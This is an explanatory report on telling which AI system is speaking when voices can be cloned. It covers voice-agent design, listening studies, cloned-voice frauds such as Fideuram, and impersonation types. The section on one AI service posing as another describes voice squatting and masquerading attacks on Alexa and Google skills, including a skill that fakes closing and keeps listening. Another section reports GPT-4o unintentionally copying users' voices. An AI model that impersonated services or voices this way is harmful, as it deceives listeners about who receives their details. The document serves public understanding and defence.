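# Identifying which AI system is speaking when voices can be cloned and synthesised

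## What it means to ask which AI system is speaking

A voice agent is an AI system that converses aloud and may act for someone during the conversation, for example by booking a table or making a payment. Voice agents now both make and answer phone calls. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Customers of Zopa, a British digital bank, can send money to friends by speaking to its AI, according to Tech.eu's *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (2026). PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes a product that phones businesses to negotiate bills and book appointments for paying subscribers.

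All of these systems talk in synthetic speech, which is speech produced by a machine, whether or not it imitates a real person. Because the same technology can copy a particular voice, someone who answers the phone has reason to wonder which system is speaking. That question has no single answer, because what sounds like one speaker often combines products from several companies and may work for someone who built none of them.

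### How a voice agent is built

Engineers call the older design a cascade, because it chains programs together. Speech recognition software turns the caller's words into text. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes a reply, and text-to-speech software (TTS) turns the reply into sound. Another component, commonly a voice activity detector, determines when the caller has finished their turn. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI concedes that its responses were slow and that information could get lost between the models.

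Newer systems often use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and puts out audio with no written text in between. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) explains that this cuts the delay and preserves information that a transcript would drop. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, splits voice from reasoning again. It listens and speaks at the same time but passes harder questions to a separate model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and speaks the result. Developers who build on it can choose that background model, including one from another company, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

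Voice agents routinely combine parts from different suppliers. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, gives a sample configuration with speech recognition from AssemblyAI, a language model from Google and a voice from Fish Audio. ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic voices, offers more than 10,000 of them and lets each customer choose which language model to use with a voice. Customers set the voice, the opening message and the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape the agent's behaviour) separately, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I create with ElevenAgents?*. ElevenLabs reports that Revolut, a digital bank, runs phone support in the UK and Europe on this platform while keeping its own models and business logic. Here ElevenLabs is a provider, a company that builds an AI system and offers it under its own name. Revolut is the deployer, the company that uses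 the system under its own authority, and its name is the one callers know.

Besides using voices from a catalogue, TTS can imitate a particular person through voice cloning. The software takes a short recording, reduces the voice to a numerical summary and uses that summary to speak any text. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that needs three seconds of speech and that anyone may download.

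Voice conversion starts from a person's speech instead of a text. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) describes it as separating the words in a recording from the identity of the voice, then rebuilding the same words in a different voice. It also works live. The converter in *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) handles speech in 20-millisecond steps without waiting for later sound. On a server processor, it needed about six seconds of computing for every hundred seconds of speech, fast enough for someone to hold a phone conversation in another person's voice.

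### Five separate questions

Someone who asks which AI system is speaking may want any of these answers:

1. Is the speech synthetic? That is, did a machine produce the sound?
2. Whose voice does it resemble? It could be a real person's, a stock voice from a catalogue or the familiar voice of another product.
3. Which generator made the sound? The generator is the particular TTS system, speech-to-speech model or conversion program that produced the audio.
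4. Which agent chose the words? An agent, in this sense, is a language model together with its instructions.
5. Who is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts?

Which AI system is speaking depends partly on how an agent is defined. In the sample code of OpenAI's *Voice agents*, an agent consists of a name, a line of instructions, a model and a list of tools. Two companies that give the same model different instructions therefore run two agents. Only one of them might have permission to refund a payment, even if their sentences have the same style.

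Knowing that a voice is AI-generated rarely tells a listener which platform produced it, and knowing the platform rarely identifies the principal, the party the system is acting for. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, distinguishes people who only want to know whether a clip is AI-generated from cases where it matters which platform the clip came from. PYMNTS reports that subscribers to Grok Bot bear legal responsibility for the calls it makes for them, so two calls from the same product can sound identical but have different principals.

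### One phone call and its variants

Suppose a call opens with "Hello, this is your bank's AI assistant." In the honest version, the bank has rented a stock voice from a voice company, whose text-to-speech system produces the sound. A language model given the bank's instructions chooses the words, and the bank is the principal. The table gives the answers for this call and five variants.

| Case | Synthetic? | Voice it resembles | Generator | Agent | Principal |
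|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own call | Yes | The stock voice | The voice company's TTS | A model with the bank's instructions | The bank |
| A second bank rents the same voice | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| A fraudster uses the bank's generator | Same | Same, if the fraudster picks or clones that voice | Same | Changes | Changes |
| The bank swaps its language model | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
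| An employee reads the model's answers aloud | No | The employee's own | None | Same | Same |
| A person imitates the assistant | No | Same, if the imitation is good | None | None: a person chose the words | Changes |

The honest second bank and the fraudster produce the same pattern. Neither a listener who remembers voices perfectly nor a laboratory that identifies generators perfectly could tell them apart. Vendors sell custom voices to banks that don't want to share one, and ElevenLabs advertises that its custom voice reinforces "the identity your customers already trust". A custom voice should keep a second bank from renting it, but it does little against a fraudster with a cloning tool and a few seconds of the assistant's recorded speech. If that tool comes from a different company, the generator changes too. A forensic test might detect the change, but only for someone who already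 knew which generator the bank uses, and few customers know that.

Swapping the language model is the least dramatic variant and probably the most common. When ElevenLabs scheduled two older Google models for removal in November 2026, it arranged to move conversations that relied on them to newer models in stages. ElevenLabs' *Models* says that customers' agents "keep running without changes". The swap can also happen during a call, because the platform tries a list of substitutes if the chosen model fails or takes too long. The default list in ElevenLabs' *LLM Cascading* contains models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The company calls the process "transparent to the end-user", meaning that the caller does not notice it. LiveKit's software can also change the voice supplier, switching to another TTS service when one fails, though not in the middle of an utterance. The question "Which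 model am I talking to?" can therefore have several true answers within one call, though most customers would not mind as long as the same bank is responsible for all the models.

Some real jobs resemble that of the employee who reads aloud. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* that more than 18,000 of the bank's customer service staff use a tool that summarises why a client is calling and suggests next steps during the conversation. These employees still choose their own words, so the answer to the agent question is partly a person and partly a model. An employee who read the suggestions out word for word would pass every test for a human voice, but a listener who took that as proof of a human decision would be wrong.

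The imitator's row depends on the equipment used. If someone impersonates the assistant through live voice conversion, the speech is synthetic and a generator is involved, but there is still no AI agent because a person chooses every word.

### Identification and verification

The bank call opens with a claim of identity, so the task is verification, which means checking whether the speaker is the one system it claims to be. Identification means working out which of many systems is speaking when there is no claim to start from. Both terms come from biometrics, the recognition of people by bodily traits. The Biometrics Institute's *Biometric modality* gives telephone banking as an example of verification, where the bank checks the customer's voice against that customer's record. For identification, a system compares an unknown voice with a whole database and passes on the likely matches for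 closer examination.

Identification is harder than verification because, as IEEE's *Biometric identification* points out, every extra record in the database is another chance for a false match. If a program wrongly matches a clip to any given system one time in a thousand, its false-match rate against a single claimed system is 0.1%. Against *n* wrong candidates, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ if the errors are independent, or about 63% for a thousand systems. The true source may also be missing from the database, which researchers call the open-set condition and IEEE treats as the realistic case.

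A common way to identify the generator behind a synthetic voice is to train a program to pick it from a fixed list, but such a program performs poorly on clips from generators outside the list. *Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes* (Negroni, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes testing whether a new clip comes from the same generator as a few clips known to share one, five in its experiments. The program need not have been trained on clips from that generator.

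The bank's customer has only one claim to check, but verifying it requires a trustworthy reference, and the customer usually has only a memory of how the assistant sounds. Standard methods for verifying voices do not fit this case either, because they were designed for people. ASVspoof is a series of competitions in detecting fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes the fifth edition, in which one task was to decide only whether a clip was bona fide (real human speech) or spoofed (synthetic or converted speech presented as real). Another task also supplied a claimed speaker, and a system had to accept that person's real voice and reject everything else, including a synthetic copy of it. The bank's genuine assistant could never pass under those rules, because its real voice is synthetic. A detector, a program that scores how likely a clip is to be synthetic,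 could at best confirm that the speaker is an AI assistant, not that it belongs to the bank.

Those two phrases are also all the caller has claimed. The greeting doesn't name the generator or the language model, and a customer deciding whether to read out an account number doesn't need to know them. The principal matters most for that decision.

### Evidence in the sound and evidence from elsewhere

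Some evidence is in the audio itself, such as the character of the voice, faint traces that a generator leaves, or a watermark (an inaudible signal that a matching program can detect). This evidence can stay with a recording when strangers share it, though compression and editing may damage it. The spoken greeting is also in the audio, but anyone can say it.

Evidence about who is speaking can also reach the listener from outside the call. In January 2026, Revolut introduced a feature that detects when a customer who opens its app is on a phone call and shows a banner stating whether the call is from Revolut (Revolut, 2026). The feature does not analyse the voice, so even a perfect clone would not help a fraudster get past it. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the speech is synthetic or who chose the words; a Revolut employee and a Revolut voice agent should produce the same confirmation.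 Android users must switch the feature on, it only helps customers who open the app, and Revolut warns that it "does not guarantee complete protection".

Documents can also provide evidence. Revolut tells customers in a written notice that its AI assistant is a fully automated service, not a human, and is provided by the Revolut company they bank with. The notice identifies who is responsible for the real assistant, but it cannot show that the voice on a particular call belongs to that assistant. Company records can provide more evidence, but the public cannot consult them. Fletcher writes that ElevenLabs has designed its systems to trace content back to the user who generated it, which helps an investigator after a fraud but does not help the person on the call.

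The makers of voice generators, phone companies, banks and forensic laboratories each have access to evidence that an ordinary listener lacks. The public therefore needs to know which of the five questions a listener can settle, and how. The most readily available means is the listener's own hearing.

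## What people can tell by listening

People who trust a voice rely on their ability to tell real speech from synthetic speech and their ability to recognise a speaker they already know. Until recently, recognising the speaker was enough. Apart from the occasional mimic, only the person themselves could produce their voice, so anyone who recognised their sister on the phone also knew that a human was speaking. With voice cloning, recognising a voice no longer shows that a human is speaking. Clones are designed to reproduce the features that listeners use to recognise someone, so even a listener who is excellent at recognising voices accepts a good clone.

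In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested listeners with ElevenLabs clones of 220 people. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the person in the other, the median was still 83%. It was only 11% for two different people with similar voices, so the listeners could tell people apart but usually took a clone for the person it copied.

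Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%.

### Short recordings

Listeners did somewhat better in older experiments, against weaker generators. In 2021, 472 people playing an online game correctly classified clips as real or fake 73% of the time. The fakes came from 13 systems. Two years later, about 27% of the synthetic clips in an experiment by Mai and colleagues fooled fluent speakers of English and Mandarin, according to Nautilus. That experiment used only one voice in each language.

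*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated the 2021 game with 1,768 players and 138 systems. Half the clips were real, and players could replay each one as often as they liked. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 listeners on 120 voices. Forty belonged to real people, 40 were ElevenLabs clones of those voices, and 40 were generated by ElevenLabs' software to fit a chosen age, sex and accent.

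The table separates synthetic from real clips. Someone who guesses will average 50% over the last two columns, whichever answer they favour.

| Experiment | Listeners | Source of the synthetic speech | Synthetic clips judged synthetic | Real clips judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 game | 472 | 13 systems | 73% | 73% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones | 61% | 67% |
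| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 30% | 72% |
| Lavan and colleagues | The same 50 | Invented ElevenLabs voices | 61% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 systems | 71% | 64% |

Listeners in Lavan's study did little better than guessing on cloned voices, but noticeably better on invented ones. The 71% in the last row is an average over old and new technology. Players caught 86% of the fakes from the ASVspoof 5 collection but only 61% of those from commercially available services.

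Müller and Choong put more weight on the last column. Accuracy on real speech fell by almost nine points between the two games, which they interpret as growing distrust of genuine recordings. But the recordings also changed. Some of the real speech in 2026 came from ASVspoof 5. Wang and colleagues explain that its speakers used their own equipment, whereas earlier ASVspoof collections consisted of studio-quality speech. Some players may have taken poor microphone quality as a sign of synthetic speech. Listeners' judgements also depend on the other clips they hear. When Lavan and colleagues mixed 40 human recordings with invented voices, listeners identified the recordings as human 81% of the time. Another group, who heard the same recordings mixed with clones, did so only 62% of the time.

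Two small studies found worse performance. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people 16 openings of scam calls, half from the text-to-speech service Play.ht and half from human readers. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time. They took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both. The experiment used only two human and two synthetic voices, so the score may depend heavily on those four. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. These listeners detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict.

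Good voice clones are nearly indistinguishable from real recordings in short clips, and Wang and colleagues write that listeners can no longer tell the best synthetic speech from real recordings. But listeners can still recognise ordinary commercial voices as synthetic. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played 199 listeners pairs of recordings of the same customer-service line, one by an actor and one by a commercial system, through a simulated phone channel. When asked which sounded more like a real person, listeners chose the system only 19% of the time.

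Comparing two versions is easier than judging a lone caller, and signal detection theory gives a rough conversion between the two tasks. It measures a listener's ability to discriminate as d′, which is 0 for someone who is guessing. An unbiased listener is right with probability Φ(d′/√2) when choosing between a pair and Φ(d′/2) when judging a single clip, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 81% on pairs implies a d′ of about 1.24, and so about 73% on single clips. The systems were also at a disadvantage, because they read out lines that the actors had improvised, without the surrounding conversation as context.

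*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that listening tests almost always use short, isolated sentences, which makes it harder to notice when a speaker's identity or accent drifts. Barrington's listeners were more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted speech.

### Conversations

A conversation gives a listener more evidence than a clip does, because the other party has to react. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking to nine speech-to-speech systems for 20 to 60 seconds at a time, then asked 397 online judges whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. Judges took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They correctly identified real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

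The systems were bad at passing as human, even with some help. The researchers told some of them to play a human role, discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine, and evened out the gaps between turns so that slow replies would not identify it. The replies made sense and fitted the conversation, but the delivery sounded artificial, with a regular rhythm, few hesitations and weak emotion.

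These results probably overstate how well an ordinary caller would do. The judges were listening to other people's conversations and only had to judge them, whereas someone on a real call is thinking about a blocked card or a missed delivery. The judgements also date from September 2025 or earlier, before the arrival of systems such as GPT-Live that can listen while they talk. Li and colleagues had to discard many human conversations because the speakers interrupted each other, which many of the systems could not imitate.

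Researchers have run large experiments on live calls with other aims. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, describes one in which 4,300 US adults discussed politics by phone with AI callers. The experiment measured how persuasive the callers were, which does not show whether listeners thought they were human.

### Training, familiarity and warnings

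Practice helps a little. Players of the 2026 game, who learned the right answer after every clip, were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time. Some of that gain may be because better players kept playing. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. Mai's listeners improved by less than 4% after hearing examples of fakes.

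Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 Mandarin speakers 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Their d′ for human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, equivalent to an unbiased listener improving from about 58% to 61% correct, but the change was not statistically significant. Afterwards they answered "AI" more often, perhaps because they had just learned that two-thirds of the voices were artificial. Their brains responded differently to real and synthetic speech after the training but not before it, so longer training might achieve more.

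General experience with AI seems to help more than a short lesson. In the test by Li and colleagues, the judges most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%, although the groups may have differed in other ways. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people who are good at detecting AI-generated faces are not necessarily good at detecting AI-generated voices.

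Knowing the speaker can help or hinder a listener. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of themselves and of a friend as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than real recordings, or about equal, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. People who know a voice well are evidently sensitive to a poor copy, at least when they sit down to rate it. On the phone, this familiarity can help an impostor. For *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloning one person's voice and calling the other from what looked like the first person's number. The cloned voice and familiar number together were highly persuasive. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher interviewed in Arshad's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026), found that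 people lower their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know.

Prompting people to listen differently does little to improve detection. Erscoi and Kinnunen varied the instructions, the emotional priming and the labels stating where a clip came from, and found that none had a main effect on detection. Warnings about the call itself are more promising. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) tested spoken warnings, played before the content of simulated scam calls, on 36 blind and 36 sighted people, and found that people heeded them. These warnings don't rely on the listener's ability to recognise a fake voice, because whoever issues them must already suspect the call.

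### Learning a company's voice

Even listeners who cannot detect that a voice is synthetic might recognise which system is speaking. If a company gives its assistant a distinctive voice, customers who get used to it will know the assistant when they hear it, much as they know a newsreader. This works only if the voice belongs to that system alone, it stays the same, listeners remember it, and nobody else can copy it.

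Stock voices don't meet the uniqueness requirement, though custom voices do. Bhatti and colleagues made their scam clips with "Michael" and "Matt", two voices from Play.ht's catalogue that an honest firm could also have used on its helpline. Providers also don't seem to have a characteristic sound that would help listeners narrow down the system. Girard and colleagues took eight stock voices from each of six systems and found that listeners' judgements varied about three-quarters as much between one system's voices as between systems. This evidence is indirect, because the listeners judged how human and how appealing the voices were and did not try to name the system.

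ChatGPT and Siri let users choose among several voices, so two people may know the same assistant by different voices. An assistant's voice can also change when the company switches to a backup supplier. A company could avoid these differences by offering only one voice and keeping it for years.

It is harder to judge how well people remember voices. Barrington's listeners usually told similar speakers apart, but they heard the two clips back to back, which is much easier than comparing a caller with a voice last heard months ago. People who talk to an assistant every day may well learn its voice, but a bank's customers, who might hear its assistant twice a year, probably won't.

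Other people can copy an AI assistant's voice. Besides the listening results on clones, Arshad cites a 2025 assessment by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, in which four of six popular cloning products let researchers copy a voice from publicly available audio after only ticking a box to say they had the right to do so. An assistant is an easier target than a private person because it will talk to anyone who calls. A slightly mechanical sound might also alert someone to a clone of a friend's voice, but it wouldn't seem suspicious in a bank's assistant.

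If a company really does use one exclusive voice, listeners have reason to suspect a supposed call from that company in any other voice, but hearing the right voice doesn't prove the call is genuine, because the voice could be cloned.

### When context does the identifying

Hardly anyone identifies a voice assistant by ear. People who open an app, speak to their own smart speaker or dial the number printed on a bank card already know whose assistant will answer, and would know it just as well if the voice changed overnight. This is why interchangeable voices cause so little trouble in daily use. These people know only which company's assistant it is, but that is enough for most customers.

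Users have this knowledge because they chose the channel, and they lose it when someone else chooses it. On an incoming call, the listener has a displayed number and a voice, and a fraudster can fake both. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no immediate defence except a code word agreed within the family, which few people have with their bank's assistant. A forwarded recording arrives with no app or device to identify the speaker. A visitor in someone else's kitchen hears an assistant whose settings they did not choose. People who cannot see a screen miss the visual warnings that some phones display. Even when a customer placed the call, what they know about the speaker can become outdated. If a human employee hands over to a voice agent, the number stays the same, and a customer who hears no announcement has only the new speaker's sound and manner to go on.

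## Impersonating people and AI assistants by voice

Impersonation by voice means getting a listener to accept a false claim about who or what is speaking. The caller may state the claim outright ("This is your bank") or let the voice imply it. A customer who has only the speaker's sound and manner to go on must trust the speaker about the rest, and the speaker may be lying. A machine can pose as a particular person or simply as a human, one AI service can pose as another, and a person can pose as an AI service. The definition doesn't depend on the equipment used. A mimic and a fraudster with cloning software make the same false claim, while a bank that rents a synthetic voice for its own helpline makes no false claim.

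### A machine posing as a particular person

Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. As Arshad recounts, a man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played a panicked voice crying "I love you, mom, I'm so sorry, I'm so scared". He ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to get dressed and leave the house. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. The caller then sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When she found nobody there, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

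The supposed daughter spoke in one outburst, and the man, who did not need to disguise his voice, did the rest of the talking. Speech systems show their weakness in conversation, and fraudsters who work this way avoid that problem because nobody can question a recording. A voicemail has the same advantage, as did the 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden to New Hampshire voters.

In October 2026, scammers also left a voicemail for a resident of Osceola County, Florida, in what sounded like the voice of Steve Moser, a captain in the sheriff's office. They used his picture too. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, links the case to a wave of calls telling people that they have missed jury duty or that police have a warrant for their arrest. The headline calls Moser a sheriff, but the sheriff is Chris Blackmon, who announced the fake. Cole does not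 report any payment or explain how the resident or the office discovered the deception.

Far more money left Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, in February 2026. The chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from a man posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a secret foreign acquisition. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which draws on a Milan court's seizure order, reports that Molesini noticed the number was not the one he had for Messina, but the familiar tone and the sender's references convinced him anyway.

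Molesini then received a phone call, apparently from Paolo Nastasi, a personal acquaintance who runs the Italian arm of the law firm A&O Shearman. Molesini thought the voice was Nastasi's, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The real Nastasi knew nothing about it, il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports. The impersonator asked for a confidentiality agreement and supplied a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper.

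The fraudsters also sent a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's head of finance, Dario Tramarin. Posing as the company's chief executive, they told him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent, confidential transfers. The real Molesini then made that request, so it matched what Tramarin had been told.

Eleven transfers worth €95.18 million went to accounts in Portugal and Hong Kong between 23 and 25 February. According to Williams, a Portuguese bank, Banco BPI, warned Fideuram on the third day that the payments looked suspicious, and internal checks then exposed the fraud. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that Fideuram spotted the irregularities itself. In both accounts, suspicion came from the payments rather than from anyone hearing something wrong with the voice. Banks and investigators recovered or froze more than half the money,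 leaving about €36 million missing according to Reuters' sources, or €39.5 million according to Williams.

Manhattan prosecutors describe a similar scheme involving a fake executive and fake lawyers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment on 5 November over alleged frauds worth $129 million. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), prosecutors allege that between July 2024 and February 2026 the accused used AI to mimic a chief executive's voice or image in calls with an employee. The fake executive allegedly asked for help with a confidential transaction and told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm, whom the accused also impersonated. ABC News lists six victims, including hospital systems in Missouri and California and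 a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million. The six account for about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

Both schemes let the victim check the story, but only with another impostor. An employee who wants to confirm the request finds a lawyer already on the line. The same thing happened at the engineering firm Arup in 2024. Arshad writes that a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected phishing until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. All were fakes, and he paid out about $25.6 million.

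### The evidence that AI made the voice

Victims and police say readily that a voice was a clone, but they seldom have a way to know.

| Case | Voice that the callers imitated | Money sent | Basis for saying that AI made the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massimo Moratti, businessman, 2025 | Italy's defence minister | Nearly €1 million, since recovered | Press reports |
| Fideuram, February 2026 | A lawyer the victim knew | About €95 million, partly recovered | Two unnamed sources and a newspaper's reconstruction |
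| Del Mastro, May 2026 | Her daughter | $5,400 | Her recognition of the voice |
| Osceola County, October 2026 | A sheriff's captain | No payment reported | The sheriff's office |
| US indictment, 2024 to 2026 | Chief executives and lawyers | More than $129 million | Prosecutors, in charges that no court has tried |

Nobody in these accounts cites a laboratory examination of a recording. The Del Mastro case has the weakest support. A mother who has just been told that her daughter is in danger, and who hears a few seconds of sobbing over the phone, might mistake an actress for her daughter. Cole notes that people in Georgia and Pennsylvania have reported scam calls in which the voice and tone resembled a local officer's, without mentioning AI. A man with the right accent could produce that resemblance with his own voice.

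The claim is stronger for Fideuram, because Molesini knew the lawyer and conversed with the caller, and it is hard to find a person who can mimic one particular lawyer. Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds on banks, of about €24 million and €2 million, in which the callers used cloned voices, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). The prosecutors have not linked the three cases.

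Scams that use cloned voices are hard to count because victims may not know whether they heard a clone or a human mimic. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, found that 12% of the scams people reported in 2025 involved AI or a deepfake. Arshad adds that this may be too low because victims do not always realise that a caller used AI. Victims can also wrongly assume that a caller used AI, particularly now that news stories about familiar voices on the phone often mention cloning. The same uncertainty applies to the 22,364 AI-related fraud complaints that the FBI recorded for 2025, with losses of roughly $893 million, a figure repeated in CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026). A detector of synthetic speech would not have helped in any of these cases where the caller was a human mimic.

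### A machine posing as some human

A voice agent can impersonate a human without pretending to be anyone the listener knows. An agent that says "Hi, it's Laura from the delivery company" falsely presents itself as a person, even if it really is calling for that company about a lost parcel.

The definition is harder to apply when the caller doesn't say what it is. Suppose a voice agent with a natural voice phones a restaurant and books a table without mentioning that it is a machine. The person taking the booking probably assumes the caller is human, since until recently fluent callers always were. On one view, the deployer has exploited that assumption, especially if it chose a voice with hesitations and breaths. On another, nobody has claimed anything, and the restaurant got the booking it wanted. A reasonable test is whether the listener would have acted differently if they had known the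 truth. The restaurant would probably have taken the booking anyway, but someone who stays on the line out of respect for what sounds like a campaign volunteer giving up an evening might well have hung up on a program.

Listening experiments suggest that this kind of impersonation is easy in a short message but was still difficult in conversation in 2025. It still appeals to fraudsters because they need no sample of anyone's voice and one person can run many calls at once. The victim also has no relative or colleague to ring for confirmation, because "Laura" is invented. Calling the delivery company's real number would reveal whether the company had made the call, but not whether the caller was human.

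### One AI service posing as another

Researchers first studied this problem on smart speakers. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant let outside developers publish small voice apps, which Amazon calls skills. A user opens one by saying its name, and the assistant has to match what it hears to a name in its store. The research describes the platforms as they were in 2018 and 2019.

In voice squatting, an attacker publishes a skill whose name the assistant will confuse with that of a legitimate skill. If a bank's skill were called "Fairbank", a user who asked for it might get an attacker's skill called "Fare Bank" instead. The survey *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019) describes attacks using similar-sounding names, paraphrased names and longer names that contain the target's. These attacks were especially feasible on Alexa because it allowed several skills to share a name.

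Zhang and colleagues tested these attacks on both platforms in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018). They hijacked more than half of a random sample of five vulnerable skills. They also tried names that add a word users are likely to say in passing. Google Assistant resisted this better than Alexa because it opened the malicious skill only when the request contained the word "app". Kumar and colleagues also demonstrated squatting.

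Voice masquerading begins after a skill has opened. The malicious skill pretends to hand over to another skill, or pretends to close, and keeps listening. Many popular skills, such as those for weather and trivia, end on their own after answering, so users had learned to expect this. A user who heard a farewell had no reason to think the skill was still running, and might then speak to it as if it were the assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that a skill could stay open indefinitely if the device kept picking up sounds from the user. Google Assistant seemed to have some protection against skills that impersonated it.

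An attacker did not need to clone a voice for this, because skills could send text to the platform and the platform's own speech software would read it out. As with the two banks that rent one voice, the user heard the same voice but was talking to a different agent, and a different party received the user's answers.

The defences therefore did not rely on the sound of the voice either. Zhang's group built a scanner that searched the stores for confusable names and found vulnerable skills on Alexa. According to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), the results suggest that squatting may have affected thousands of users. The group also built a detector for masquerading that used the context of the conversation and had a reported accuracy of 95%.

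Squatting in its original form needs a store of apps that people open by speaking a name, so it does not threaten someone who dials a number or taps an icon. It could return wherever an assistant chooses a service or looks up a phone number for its user, since the assistant might pick one with a similar name. Masquerading works almost the same way over the telephone. A voice agent can say it is transferring the caller to the security department, play some hold music and continue in a different voice. The caller has only the first speaker's word that a transfer took place.

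### A voice that nobody chose

A system can also take on someone else's voice with no impostor involved. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in 2024, could generate a voice from a short clip of it, and the user's speech in any conversation supplies such a clip. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists unauthorised voice generation as a risk and reports that the model sometimes did it unintentionally. OpenAI's test material included clips in which the model replied in a voice copied from the prompt.

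OpenAI restricted the product to preset voices that it had created with voice actors. It then added a separate classifier that checks the output as the model produces it. If the speaker does not match the chosen preset, the classifier blocks the output and the system ends the conversation. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, which included other preset voices and an assortment of human samples, the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice.

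That score depends on which deviations OpenAI counted as meaningful, and a slight drift may not qualify. A classifier that works on live sound also needs some sound to judge, so a user might hear a moment of the wrong voice before the call stops. Still, OpenAI is far better placed than a listener to detect the wrong voice, because it knows which voice the system should be using and only has to check the output against a reference. Someone who later hears a recording of such a slip has neither the knowledge nor the reference, and could mistake the model's words for the user's.

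### A person posing as an AI service

A human fraudster might want to pass for a machine because people are used to giving machines their details. Callers type card numbers into automated menus and, at some banks, now speak payment instructions to an AI. A caller who would hesitate to read a security code to a stranger may read it to what seems to be the bank's assistant, assuming no one is listening.

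A person needs little acting skill to impersonate an AI assistant, because live voice conversion can supply the assistant's voice. The impostor can also handle unexpected questions that a system might answer badly. A company can deceive its customers in the same way by having staff operate a product that it sells as automatic. The customers then know which company they are dealing with and are misled only about who chooses the words. It is hard to know how often either deception happens, because victims who believe they spoke to a machine will report that they did.

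### Calling back and code words

The usual advice for a suspicious call is to hang up and ring the person on a saved number, never the one that called. CaraComp recommends this and a family code word that nobody has posted online. Hyun, the marketing researcher Arshad interviewed, also recommends a code word, known only to the two people concerned.

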